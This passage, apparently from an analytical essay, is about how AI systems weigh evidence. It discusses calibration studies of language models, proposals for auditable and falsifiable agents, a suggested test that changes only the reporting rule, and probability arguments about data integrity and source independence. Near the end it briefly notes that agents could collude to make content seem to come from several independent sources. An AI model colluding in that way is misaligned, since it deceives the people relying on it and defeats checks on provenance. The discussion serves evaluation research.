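The model's confidence mostly moved in the right direction but not far enough. Good evidence raised accuracy by 18.5 percentage points and confidence by only 6.1, largely because confidence was already far too high without any evidence. Removing half of the supporting text lowered accuracy by 9.5 points but confidence by only 3.8. On mathematics problems with contradictory working, confidence was 88.3% and accuracy was 16.5%. Text about a different question lowered confidence more than outright contradictions did, although it should have had no effect.

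In another test, every piece of evidence contained the right answer, but some was attributed to an authoritative source and some to a weaker one, such as an anonymous post. The models' stated confidence was higher with the authoritative source. Their confidence therefore depended on the claimed source of the evidence as well as its content, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they evaluate nothing. This is still well short of good judgement, and newer models may do better or worse.

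Kim and colleagues changed the evidence itself or the source's standing. They did not change the rule by which somebody had selected the evidence.

### Proposals for trustworthy agents

Marchal and colleagues want AI agents to have three properties. An agent should be demonstrably competent, including at judging how reliable evidence is. It should behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by being truthful, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its beliefs. Its claims should be falsifiable, meaning they are stated so that others could prove them wrong. On request, it should explain which tools and criteria it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold.

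They also propose technical support for these properties, including verifiable credentials for agents, signed provenance chains and standard logs. They accept that provenance tools are not enough because AI can, for example, mislead with an image that isn't AI-generated by taking it out of context.

An audit trail could be accurate and still fail to reveal the problem with the car ban, because it would list five authentic passages and the weight given to each. In Marchal and colleagues' example log entry, an agent names its sources and the measure it used to weight them. With little extra work, the log could also record how the search chose those sources and how many similar passages it passed over, which could expose the campaign group's additions.

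Marchal and colleagues also want developers to reward agents for looking for evidence against their own conclusions, which they thought agents did not yet do on their own. That would help most with the unpublished trials, where the problem is that the agent never looked for the missing evidence.

A weakness of any such scheme is that a model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story made up afterwards, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. If the account includes a condition under which the conclusion would no longer hold, the obvious check is to create that condition and see whether the agent still reaches the same conclusion.

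### Changing only the reporting rule

The arguments above suggest a behavioural test of justification, though it is not an established benchmark. An evaluator would keep the documents fixed, change only the stated reporting rule, and check whether the system's confidence changes as it should.

The treatment with three positive trials would be the first test item. The system receives the same three signed reports each time, along with the number of trials and how often useful and useless treatments pass. In one version of the prompt, somebody picked the three trials before the results were known, and in another, the advocate shows every positive result he has. The right answers are 92.7% and 3.3%, respectively. A system that reports 90% both times is using the reports but ignoring how they were selected.

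For a score, we can compare the system's movement with the correct movement, both in log-odds:

sensitivity = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) / (*c*₂ − *c*₁).

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the log-odds of the system's answers under the two rules, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are those of the correct answers. A score of 1 is ideal, and 0 means the rule had no effect. If a system drops from 90% to 50%, it scores 0.37, so its answer moved in the right direction but made only about a third of the correction.

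The test needs controls because a system might become doubtful whenever a prompt mentions selection. Some changes to the selection rule should leave its confidence unchanged, such as whether a clerk or a computer picked the three trials in advance, while others should raise it. GPT-4o's reaction to irrelevant text shows why these controls matter, as do the warnings that made models in Robinson and colleagues' study reject good advice along with bad.

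It also matters who states the rule. Basta and colleagues point out that anyone can vouch for a source without giving anything up, so such assurances should carry little weight when the speaker may want something different from the listener. If the advocate says that he picked the trials in advance, the system should give the claim less weight than if an independent registrar says so. But if he admits that these are his only positive results, the system should probably believe him, since the admission hurts his case.

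A harder version would leave the rule out of the prompt but let the system find it by opening a log. This would show whether the system looks for a defeater before it answers. Researchers should also replace trials with other subjects, such as product reviews or passages about car bans, since a model may recognise a textbook puzzle. The exact answer is often unknown for such material, but the direction of the change is usually clear.

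Passing the test would not prove that a system's beliefs are justified. The system might apply stated rules perfectly and still fail when nobody knows the rule, or rely on a registrar who is lying. Failing would be more informative, because if a system's confidence stays the same when the support for its conclusion collapses, its confidence did not rest on that support. A reductionist would say that the system lacks reasons to trust the selection, while a non-reductionist who shares Goldberg and Henderson's view would say that it does not respond to defeaters. A reliabilist would say that it has failed to distinguish a reliable process from an unreliable one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could deny that any of this concerns belief and still prefer advice from a system that passes.

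### Whether integrity is even necessary

Data integrity is not enough for justified belief, and in general it is not necessary either. In the earlier example, matching reports from five independent witnesses raised a claim's probability from 50% to 97%. If the system then learns that one report is a forgery, it can discard that report, and the other four still support the claim at 94%.

A system can have strong evidence for a claim without identifying which reports are forged. Suppose the claim starts at 50% probability, and each witness independently reports it 80% of the time if it is true and 40% if it is false. Each report also has a separate 10% chance of being replaced by a forgery that supports the claim whether or not it is true. Five supporting reports then make the claim about 95% probable. If integrity checks ruled out forgery, the same five reports would raise that figure by only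 about two percentage points, to 97%.

Five supporting reports are weaker evidence if one attacker could have forged them all. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker forged the whole set, and otherwise all are genuine, the five reports make the claim only 78% probable. Each report is as likely to be forged as before, but a single act of tampering can now make all five agree. Integrity checks are therefore most useful when many beliefs depend on one database or channel, as they often do in AI systems.

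GPT-4o's results include a rough parallel. When Kim and colleagues added contradictions to the supporting text, the model's accuracy fell by only one percentage point. But the original sentences were all still there, and the model could answer most of the questions without them. Its confidence hardly changed either, so it may also have missed a conflict that should have made it less confident.

The independence of sources is harder to certify than the integrity of data. Five signatures made with five different keys may all come from one person, and Marchal and colleagues warn that agents could collude to produce content that seems to come from several independent sources.

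Even honest and independent sources can agree in a misleading way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two detectives investigate a theft. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing them, and their agreement makes you more confident. If you had asked each detective for the thief's name, you would have learned that at least one was wrong.
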